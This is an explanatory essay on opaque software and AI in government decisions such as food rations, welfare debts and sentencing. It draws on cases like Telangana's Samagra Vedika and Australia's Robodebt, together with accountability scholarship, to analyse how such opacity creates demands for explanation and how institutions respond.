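# Opaque AI in public decisions: how it creates demands for accountability and how institutions respond

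## What opacity and accountability mean in public decisions

Governments use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a benefit, a visa, care at home or early release from prison. The term *public decision system* covers all such software, from a fixed set of eligibility rules to a language model of the kind behind chatbots. A decision is opaque when people with a stake in it cannot find out, or cannot understand, how the public body reached it. Accountability means that a decision-maker must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Opacity makes accountability harder because people cannot easily question a decision they cannot follow, but a public body can still be held to account for an opaque decision or escape accountability for a clear one.

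In 2021 officials in the Indian state of Telangana refused to renew the food card of Bismillah Bee, a poor woman in Hyderabad, because their records wrongly showed that her family owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, but a system called Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched him to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Reporters reconstructed the case in the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). With help from a local charity, Bee traced the car's registration number to its real owner. The officials admitted the mistake but rejected her again, saying her family earned too much, which the reporters found was also untrue.

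Samagra Vedika combines records from up to 30 government databases into one profile per resident. Clerks spell names and addresses differently across databases, so the software cannot just look for identical entries. Amnesty International (2024), which tried to audit the system, describes the usual method: a trained algorithm compares records in pairs, scores how likely each pair is to describe the same person, and groups the records that seem to belong together. The result then follows from a plain eligibility rule that bars households with a four-wheeled vehicle from having a food card. Officials could overrule the result only if they supplied reasons and evidence.

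Nobody Bee dealt with could tell her how the match had come about. The state refused the reporters' request for the source code, saying that the vendor, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. SQ Masood, the activist who took the excluded families' case to court, told the reporters that people could once get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know". The state's senior information technology official replied that the old system of home visits had depended on officials' discretion and was itself opaque and corrupt.

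### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that earlier writers had tended to conflate: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning. The legal philosopher John Danaher describes all three and gives a remedy for each in *What's happening inside the black box* (2016).

Secrecy is opacity that somebody chooses. Companies keep their methods from competitors, and governments worry that people who know how a fraud check works will change their behavior to pass it. Because this opacity is chosen, people can undo it by changing trade secret law or, where full publication would do harm, by letting appointed auditors inspect the methods. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls such cases "shallow opacity", meaning that whoever holds power could give a justification if they wanted to. Secrecy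 is sometimes justified, but Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers can also cite gaming and trade secrets to hide their self-interest.

Lack of technical knowledge is different because it depends on who is looking. If an agency published the source code of its benefits system, most claimants still wouldn't understand it. Danaher proposes slow, educational remedies, such as programming lessons in schools or journalists who specialise in explaining technical matters to the public. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary human limits produce the same result. That is fairer to claimants than "illiteracy", Burrell's word for part of this problem, which can make it sound like their failing. Agencies can lack the knowledge too. Arkansas used an algorithm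 to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain" how it worked. De Liban eventually worked it out alone, so a person with enough reason to try could understand the algorithm.

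Inscrutability is the opacity that remains even when a system is fully disclosed to someone capable of reading it. A machine-learning model derives its own rules from examples, sometimes billions of them, each with thousands of recorded properties. In a neural network, each layer of simple units combines numbers from the layer before. A network for recognising pictures may pick out edges in its first layer and faces several layers later, but the combinations in between may not match anything people have a word for. An engineer can print every number in the model and still be unable to say why it produced a particular result. According to Danaher, the only real remedy is to build the system differently.

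Scholars disagree about how often inscrutability is the real obstacle. Cofone and Strandburg think that people exaggerate the problem. An agency can disclose what objective it gave a model and which data it trained the model on, and outsiders can learn a good deal from both without understanding the calculations. Bee's case supports their view. The matching software may well have been inscrutable, but anyone shown the two names and the car registration could see the error. She needed the record that the state held against her, and examining the model would have added little.

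### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. He wanted a definition that one could check for, since the word often means little more than good government. The actor is the official or agency that exercises power, and the forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal duty to account for its conduct to the forum, which it does in three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

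Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. He excludes consultation because asking the public what it wants before a policy begins is different from answering for the policy afterwards.

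In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Madalina Busuioc (2020) examines how learned algorithms affect each of these three stages. Busuioc concentrates on the most common arrangement in government, in which software advises and an official decides. Software cannot answer to a court, so the actor in Bovens's sense is still a person or an agency, who must give reasons whatever software they have bought.

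Accountability fails first at the informing stage. A vendor may withhold its method from the agency that uses it, which leaves the agency with no explanation to pass on. Even when the method is open, it may involve more interacting factors than a judge or caseworker can hold in mind, and they tend to accept the score without questioning it.

Opacity also weakens questioning, because a forum that cannot see the logic of a decision cannot challenge it. In 2016 an assessor typed a disabled Arkansas woman's answers into a laptop and told her that she would get about four hours of help a day. When she protested, the assessor replied, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me". The answer was honest, but it gave her no reasons to question. Busuioc adds that questions should cover design choices. Any system used to find ineligible claimants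 will miss some of them and lead to false accusations against some honest people, and its designers can usually reduce one error only by risking more of the other. Choosing the balance is a political decision, though it may appear in the code as a single number. The forum must also ask the official how much weight the score carried and whether the decision would have been different without it.

The last stage depends on the other two. People who cannot tell why they lost cannot show that the decision was wrong, and the agency doesn't receive complaints that would have alerted it to a fault. Busuioc's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A Wisconsin judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing a man to six years in prison and five of supervision. Neither the judge nor the defendant knew how the company calculated the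 score, but the state's Supreme Court found no breach of due process. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, records that the court did require written warnings about the tool's limits and prohibited letting the score determine the sentence. Rost also points out that anyone with statistical training could have assessed COMPAS if given access. Busuioc's most vivid case of broken accountability therefore involves secrecy, and doesn't directly support her worry about models that nobody can understand.

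### Four kinds of system

The problems that disclosure could fix depend on what information there is to disclose. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government software by what officials, auditors and citizens can do with it. Four of its categories cover most cases.

**Fixed rules.** Programmers write the policy into code, as they did for ACCESS, Florida's platform for public benefits. A reader with the code can trace any result to the rule that produced it, though this is tedious when thousands of rules overlap. The code does not show how the rules affect people. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. Reading the law may not reveal the rules in the software either. *When Government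 Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the US Social Security Administration changed a setting in its disability software, but not the regulation, so that examiners could no longer base a determination on one particular rule.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a statistical tool to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, which gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. If the county discloses the weights, an auditor can see which facts raise a family's score and by how much, but not whether the weights are fair. The weights come from old child welfare records, so if caseworkers treated some families more harshly than others, the weights reflect that, and an auditor can't detect it from the weights alone.

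Statistical scores and more complex models both learn their weights from data, but a complex model has no short list of weights to read. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review. The department keeps some of the criteria confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Its public description leaves open whether the model is a complex one. If it is, publishing everything would give outsiders the training data, the test results and the model's internal numbers, but no readable reason for the choice of any one claim. They would have to feed it cases and see which ones it picked. They could also look at the results of the reviews, which doesn't require access to the model. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group,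 found that only 21 per cent of these reviews turn up a payment error.

**A language model.** New York City built its MyCity chatbot on language models from outside companies to guide business owners through local regulations. The chatbot wrongly told some of them that employers may take a cut of their workers' tips. The city could publish its instructions to the model and a log of the answers, but not how the model was trained, because the provider did that and the city has no control over it. Even with the provider's full cooperation, there would be no rule about tips to find and correct. Unlike the other kinds, language models can be asked for their reasons, but this can mislead people because the reply will be fluent and nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. MyCity only gave advice, but such models are moving closer to decisions. Axios reports that New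 Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment claims. Rystrøm and colleagues put agents, which are language models that can act through other software, in a fifth category.

Real systems mix these kinds. Telangana used a learned model to match records and a fixed rule to decide eligibility based on the result. The state published its eligibility rules, but they didn't explain how the matching worked, which was the doubtful step.

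### Transparency, explanation and accountability

Transparency, explanation and accountability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone can understand it or act on it. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular result, in terms its recipient can use. Accountability requires a forum with the standing to demand answers and act on them. Bovens insists on this requirement, arguing that open government helps a forum do its work but that information released to the general public may never reach one.

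If Telangana had published the source code of Samagra Vedika, it would have been more transparent, but Bee would have been no better informed. She did get a thin explanation, "You own a car." That was the actual reason for the refusal, and it was specific enough for her to disprove. Disproving it did not help her, because the people who saw her proof were free to find another reason to refuse her.

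Accountability came through the courts. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check, through field visits, all 1.9 million food cards it had deleted since 2016. By July of that year officials had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications for a fresh check and approved 15,471, or about 7.5 per cent. The state had put its error rate in attributing cars and houses to people below 5 per cent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the applicants were not a random sample and some cards may have been deleted for other reasons. Still, the court established, without seeing the system's code, that thousands of families had lost food they were entitled to.

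Busuioc calls transparency necessary for accountability, though not sufficient. The Telangana case suggests a small amendment, that the forum needs information about the decisions and can sometimes get it through home visits. These visits are slow and leave the cause of the errors in place. Bee still had no card in January 2024, and when Telangana later invited applications for new cards, it screened them with Samagra Vedika, as South First reported in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

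## Why unexplained public decisions create a demand for accountability

Bismillah Bee's complaint was that the state had its facts wrong. She would also have had a complaint if officials had refused her for an illegal reason, or had reached the right answer in a way nobody could follow. In *AI's “Black Box” Problem*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman distinguishes three problems with opacity: it can lead to inferior decisions, give cover to impermissible ones, and make the process illegitimate whatever the result.

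The three complaints need different remedies. An agency could cut its error rate by testing its software, without explaining anything. But testing would not resolve the complaint about process, which would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

### Errors and forbidden grounds

Officials and programmers make mistakes and occasionally cheat. Other people usually catch these faults by checking how a decision was made, and people who expect to be checked are more careful. Opacity prevents this checking, so a hidden process will tend to contain more faults than an open one, and the faults will last longer.

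Chesterman gives two examples of companies using software to deceive regulators. Volkswagen wrote code that made its cars seem to pollute less during tests than they did in normal use. Uber designed a version of its app that identified users who seemed to work for regulators and made it harder for them to gather evidence. Amazon's program for screening job applicants was unintentionally biased. After being trained on ten years of data, it rated women's applications below men's. A rejected applicant could not have discovered this, because a single rejection looks the same whatever the reason. Amazon shut the program down after its programmers found the bias.

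People often draw more from this argument than it supports. Outsiders can catch many errors from results alone, as happened in the Telangana field visits. Results are less useful for showing whether a decision rested on legally forbidden grounds. If a system refuses women more often than men, an auditor can see the gap in the figures but still has to find out what the system relied on before saying whether the law allows it. In both cases, it is a competent inspector who needs access, and nothing so far gives an agency a reason to explain itself to the person it refused.

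### Contesting a decision

That reason comes from a welfare case that New York City residents brought in the late 1960s because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a hearing. After they sued, the city adopted a procedure in which a caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the person no longer qualified, the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask for a review and could submit a written statement for it. If the reviewing official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could ask for a full hearing afterwards.

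In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the majority held that this was not enough. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who qualifies for welfare and loses it may have nothing to live on while an appeal goes ahead.
2. Officials sometimes get the facts wrong, or misapply the rules to them.
3. People can correct such a mistake only if they know the case against them and can answer it.
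4. Therefore an agency must give its reasons, and hear the recipient's answer, before it stops the payments.

For the third step, the justices quoted an earlier ruling that "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed to the individual". They added that the official who decides should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it, to show that the official relied only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing.

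The justices found no fault with the city's letters, but objected that recipients could not speak to the official who made the decision, even though most of them lacked the education to argue their case in writing. The justices took for granted that an agency has reasons and that a caseworker can discuss them. That may not hold when software makes the decision.

The duty does not require officials to write a full opinion. They may also act first and hold a hearing later when the public is in danger and the private loss matters less, as when they seize food unfit to eat. Justice Black objected in his dissent that, with more than nine million Americans receiving public assistance, the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing until it had held a hearing. The majority admitted that the state would probably never get this money back, but thought that the recipients' need outweighed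 the expense.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes what happened to these protections when American states automated their benefits programmes. Systems in California and Texas ended some people's benefits without notice. Elsewhere, people received notices that barely explained the decision. In Colorado and Texas, the software kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could review how it had reached a result. People who did not know the grounds for a decision were less likely to ask for a hearing, and those who got one had little basis for an argument. Citron also expected that hearing officers would tend to believe the computer. *The Algorithm Said No* (2026), an opinion piece in The Contrarian, again objects that the reason in a benefits notice is now "a code you can't contest".

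People who know the grounds for a decision can still lose when they challenge it, as Bee did even after disproving them. The ruling in *Goldberg* also addresses this problem, at least in principle, by requiring an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision.

### One rule, thousands of cases

Programmers who misread a rule harm everyone it applies to, whereas a caseworker who makes the same mistake harms only the people on one caseload. The damage from a hidden fault therefore grows with the number of cases it affects, and so does the value of an explanation that reveals it.

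Colorado is Citron's main example. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. Another denied it to pregnant women, in breach of federal law. The system also granted benefits wrongly, such as food stamps for students who did not work enough hours to qualify. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised its results. Those workers entered fictitious data to get round the errors. A newspaper reported on the cancer rule in May 2005, and the state corrected it in March 2007.

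Citron also wants courts to weigh the cost of an expert who examines benefits software against the errors avoided in every case the software will go on to decide. When American courts decide how much process a person is due, they weigh the person's loss, and how far an extra safeguard would prevent errors, against what the safeguard would cost the government. Experts who can analyze this software are expensive. Suppose the work costs $50,000 and the claimant has lost $2,000. On those figures, a court would refuse to require it. But if the expert finds a faulty rule that would have cost another 1,000 people the same amount, the $50,000 saves about $2 million. Most safeguards don't bring savings in later cases. A hearing for one suspended schoolchild, for example, doesn't reduce the cost of the next child's hearing.

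The calculation works only if somebody corrects the rule, which took Colorado almost two years in the cancer case. It also suits fixed rules best, because a programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code and every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost. An error in a learned model may not come from a single line of code, so a repair might fix only part of the problem, and someone would have to check that it had not caused new errors elsewhere.

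Sometimes people need very little information to expose a repeated fault. Australia's scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, known as Robodebt, spread a person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. A casual worker might earn $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The software would treat her as having earned the average, $650, in each fortnight she claimed benefits, and send her a debt notice. Anyone who has done seasonal work could spot the mistake from a one-sentence description of the method. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), uses the case to argue that people can often hold an agency to account even if they know only the general rule it applies.

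### Reasons owed to citizens

Vredenburgh's main argument also applies to people who have not yet lost anything. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to score its teachers and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the firings. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

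Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. A teacher who does not know how the model scores her will struggle to do any of these, even while she still has her job. For Vredenburgh, such an interest gives rise to a right if it is weighty and widespread, faces a standing threat, and is better protected by explanations than by the alternatives, without too great a burden on others. It is weighty in institutions like most public agencies, which people cannot avoid and where those higher up have authority over others but knowledge of the rules and the facts is scattered through the ranks. Even the people in charge may therefore not know enough to make fair rules.

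Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing is no substitute for an explanation, even if it would cost less to provide. Her example is Kyle Behm, an American job applicant whom several employers rejected after he took personality tests. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no such help, and they could not tell from a bare score why the employer thought it mattered or whether it was fair to use.

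A harder problem is that an explanation detailed enough to be accurate may be too difficult for people to use, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, with general information about what tends to produce the result people want. Experts who are free to consult could help provide it.

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those in power owe explanations mainly to the public. Power over other people is objectionable because those who hold it may interfere with others wrongly, stand above them, and take decisions out of their common control. Good results may outweigh these objections, but removing them also requires the powerful to follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation. If citizens cannot tell whether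 the powerful meet these requirements, they cannot enforce the procedures or withdraw the authorisation. Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions to a reasonably competent citizen.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of whom it picked. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish that she did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar doubts that the passer-by has any reason to obey. The example is persuasive about authority, but it does not show that citizens should know why officials decide as they do, because a badge would have solved the constable's problem without giving any reasons. Lazar supports that further claim by comparing a community with a person who settles everything by horoscope. Even if things happen to go well, that person is less in charge of their life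 than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. A community that relies on a model nobody understands loses some control over its affairs in the same way.

According to Lazar, citizens need to know which rules a system applies, whether anyone altered those rules to suit the software, what data the system learned from, and whether it treats like cases alike. They should also be able to find out whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a result, and which people were responsible. Lazar does not expect agencies to explain the mathematics. An agency also need not explain every decision, as long as it could if asked.

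Lazar and Vredenburgh would want different things from Telangana. A public account of how Samagra Vedika matches records might satisfy Lazar, but it would not have told Bee about Syed Hyder Ali's car. The right Vredenburgh defends would belong to Bee herself, but she still would not have learned about the car if she got only a high-level description of the rules. The reasoning in *Goldberg* more directly supports giving her the record she needed. *No right to an explanation* disagrees with both philosophers and denies that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, even of a specific bureaucratic decision.

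### Whether officials are easier to understand

Telangana's senior information technology official called the old home visits opaque. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) develops the same objection at length. Much human judgement rests on impressions and hunches. A credit checker may prefer a well-groomed applicant to a dishevelled one, and people often mistake their own motives or invent reasons afterwards. If the public accepts this from officials, it seems unfair to demand more of software. The public may not notice the inconsistency. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a suggestion by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

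Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces that argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes the second premise. He argues that the hidden processes in human minds are much the same from one person to the next, and that we have had a long time to learn what they lead to, whereas AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly. An AI system could therefore be as opaque as a person and still be more dangerous. Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, but fears that AI will be racist in new ways that are better hidden.

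Hill offers little evidence that human prejudice is so uniform, and anyone who has taken the same problem to two offices may doubt it. A simpler reason to hold software to a higher standard is that a program's hidden bias can affect every claimant in the state, rather than one official's caseload. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

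The disagreement is smaller than Hill's version makes it look. Zerilli and colleagues think there should be a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they oppose the demand to see a model's inner workings, since nobody asks to see those of a judge's brain. People usually justify even important decisions in a few sentences that pick out the decisive factor, and a longer, more technical answer can leave the listener worse off. Lazar and Vredenburgh do not insist on seeing inner workings either. Lazar points out that a public body can explain an official's decision without reading the official's mind, by showing what procedure and evidence the official used and who gave the official authority to decide. It could do the same for software. Vredenburgh also applies the right to bureaucracies that use no algorithms, so her version does not hold software to a stricter standard than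 people.

### Accuracy instead of reasons

Chesterman accepts putting results before explanation in medicine, but thinks legal decisions are different. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that experts understand, and trials can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. The same reasoning favours an accurate public decision system over one that people can follow. But a court has to assess the person in front of it, and a forecast drawn from a larger set of cases does not do that.

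Lazar's reply applies outside the courts too. Patients can accept a mysterious treatment because they have grounds to trust their doctors, their doctors want them to get well, and researchers have measured the treatment's effects. People subject to a government's software often have none of these assurances. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that the defendant will get into trouble if released before trial, nobody will know whether the prediction was right. Lazar adds that accuracy would not be enough even if one could measure it, since people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

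Someone who cares only about results will not be persuaded by the dictator example, but should still worry about how those results are measured. This worry is weaker for some benefits decisions, because whether a family owns a car has a definite answer, so an agency can check its error rate in a way that a bail court cannot. But even a system that is right about 95 per cent of a million households is wrong about 50,000 of them, and a household cannot show that it is one of the 50,000 without knowing what the agency believes about it.

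Agencies can sometimes make accurate decisions and still give reasons for them. Under *Goldberg*, officials have to state their grounds and their evidence, which is much less than explaining how a machine works. An agency could use a complex model to select claims for checking, then refuse a claim only on facts that a caseworker has confirmed and can put to the claimant. One objection that *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines is that disclosure helps people game a system. This approach would partly address that objection, because the agency would tell the claimant about her own case and could keep its selection method secret.

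### Explanations and trust

Several experiments have tested whether explanations make people trust automated decisions more. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used two invented cases: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the algorithm's result affected trust more than giving access to the algorithm did. Some of this effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. The results differed between the two cases, so an agency could not count on them in a new setting.

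Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access mattered too. The FORRT project's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed.

For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to make recommendations to citizens, and tested it in two representative survey experiments. The first, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, the rationale, and both together. All three raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions for getting the outcome they wanted. An earlier summary of the research, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), describes the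 effect of these instructions on trust as "limited but real".

The kind of explanation mattered surprisingly little in the first experiment. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may trust a recommendation more because they see the government trying to explain it, regardless of what the explanation says. If so, an agency could gain trust with a vague or even false explanation. Grimmelikhuijsen's finding about human decision-makers raises a similar doubt, because an explanation may make people trust an official more even if the official understands the software no better than before. Lazar points out that people can feel they understand something when they do not.

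A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence of accountability. In Bovens's sense, accountability requires somebody to question the decision-maker, and people who trust a decision may be less inclined to question it. Trust is still useful, because people who distrust good police advice will not benefit from it. But an experiment on accountability would have to include some wrong decisions and count how many people noticed them, how many appealed and how many won. A good explanation would raise trust in correct decisions and lower it in mistaken ones, as "You own a car" must have done for Bee.

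## Finding out what is hidden, from whom and why

To make a public decision system accountable, people first have to find out what information is hidden and from whom. In Bismillah Bee's case, no single document would have given everyone what they needed. She needed the one record that linked her family to a car, an auditor would have needed the error rate for all the system's matches, and a local official would have needed to know how that match came about.

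The procedure has four steps: listing the people who need to understand the system, identifying what each of them cannot see, tracing each gap to its cause, and choosing a remedy that acts on that cause.

### People, gaps and causes

The person affected needs to know what facts the agency holds about them, what rule it applied and how to respond. A caseworker needs to know why the software picked a file and what to do if the choice looks wrong. The head of the agency needs to know whether the system is legal, how often it makes mistakes and what the contractor built. An auditor needs the rules or the model, the test results, and records complete enough to reconstruct past decisions. A court needs the grounds and legal authority for the decision under review, and sometimes evidence of what officials knew.

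Reformers can easily overlook that an AI system may be opaque even to the caseworkers who use it. In *AI in the public sector*, Imogen Parker describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on a commercial system that flagged families to social care staff as high risk. Some of its risk categories were vague, such as "general concerns" or "undesirable behaviour", and staff did not know what these meant or why the system applied them. One worker wondered what to say on the phone to a family when nothing had happened to them. Publishing a notice about the system would have helped the families, who did not know it existed, but the worker still could not have explained why a family had been flagged.

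Secrecy, lack of knowledge and inscrutability cause many of these gaps. A fourth cause is scattered responsibility, where several agencies and suppliers each know their own part of a system and nobody answers for the whole. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, calls this a problem of "many hands". Suppliers make it worse when they claim trade secrecy over their part. When a decision goes wrong, each party can blame the others. Rystrøm and colleagues list three candidates for blame: the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it.

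Divided responsibility can hide a fault even when no supplier is keeping secrets. In 2022 the Australian Parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider job seekers' circumstances before cancelling their benefits. The employment department and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, failed to update their software. According to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, the software unlawfully cancelled the payments of 9,642 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Anyone could read the new law, and the agencies had the software, but their quality checks missed the mismatch for more than two years.

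| Cause | Question to ask | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Does somebody have the answer and refuse to give it? | A duty to disclose, or private inspection by an appointed auditor where publication would do harm |
| Lack of knowledge | Would an expert understand the material this person already has? | Plain-language notices, staff training, access to independent experts |
| Inscrutability | Would an expert who had everything still be unable to say why? | A simpler model, or tests of its results combined with separate grounds for each decision |
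| Scattered responsibility | Does each party know only its own part? | One official who answers for the whole, shared records, and contracts that oblige suppliers to explain their part |

It makes sense to ask about secrecy first, because outsiders can't tell whether a model is inscrutable until an expert has examined it. The same system may be kept secret from the claimant, hard for the caseworker to understand and clear to the programmer. In that case, the agency needs one remedy for the claimant and another for the caseworker, but it doesn't need to change the model.

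Sometimes asking all four questions reveals nothing hidden. People can see how the system works and know that it is wrong, but officials keep using it. More information will not help then, and somebody needs the power to stop the officials.

### Robodebt

Anyone can work out by hand how large a false debt Robodebt's averaging could produce. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight she was on benefit.

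Suppose that claimants can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then lose 50 cents for every further dollar. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would lose half of A$900, or A$450. Over 13 fortnights she would seem to owe A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income for the time she had a job, but she was not claiming then, so this error does not reduce the apparent debt.

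The department then asked the claimant to explain the discrepancy, and demanded the money if she could not. In the earlier manual process, staff had investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies a year. In 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, investigated the new process after a wave of complaints. In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) reports that the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. The department saved effort partly by no longer using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so claimants had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held several years before.

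Many people who complained to Glenn's office had not realised that the department would average their income unless they entered their pay for each fortnight. The first letters left out the phone number of the team that handled these debts, so people rang the general line, where staff did not always know how the system worked. Much of the opacity for claimants and frontline staff was therefore a lack of knowledge, which a clear letter and some training would have removed.

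The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that the proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the social services department's earlier advice that using it in this way was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in that department while they were preparing the proposal.

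Glenn had better access than almost anyone outside the department. He examined the software's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. He also warned that a debt could be wrong if that information was incomplete. But he could not have learned from the rules that government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was legal. According to the Royal Commission, his office received that advice with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed, and did not receive the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and did not send either official's case to prosecutors because there was not enough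 admissible evidence.

After the government suspended the scheme, the agency discovered that its records did not show which debts were based on averaging. Staff had to go through them by hand, and the agency went on collecting money in the meantime, as ZDNet reported from a later Ombudsman's investigation. The eventual count was 507,000 averaged debts. A single database field recording the method when the software created each debt would have prevented much of this.

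After claimants brought a class action in November 2019, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, declared such debts invalid and approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants added a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved A$475 million in compensation.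 The government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

More disclosure would not have solved everything. Beach notes that the government kept the scheme going even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. People who appealed could win, but the software would keep using averaging for everyone else.

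### From the Royal Commission to a federal framework

iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the software as a rigid set of business rules that could do only what its programmers had specified. The Commission's best-known recommendations nevertheless cover automation in general. It recommended that agencies automating decisions explain the process on their websites in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit these systems.

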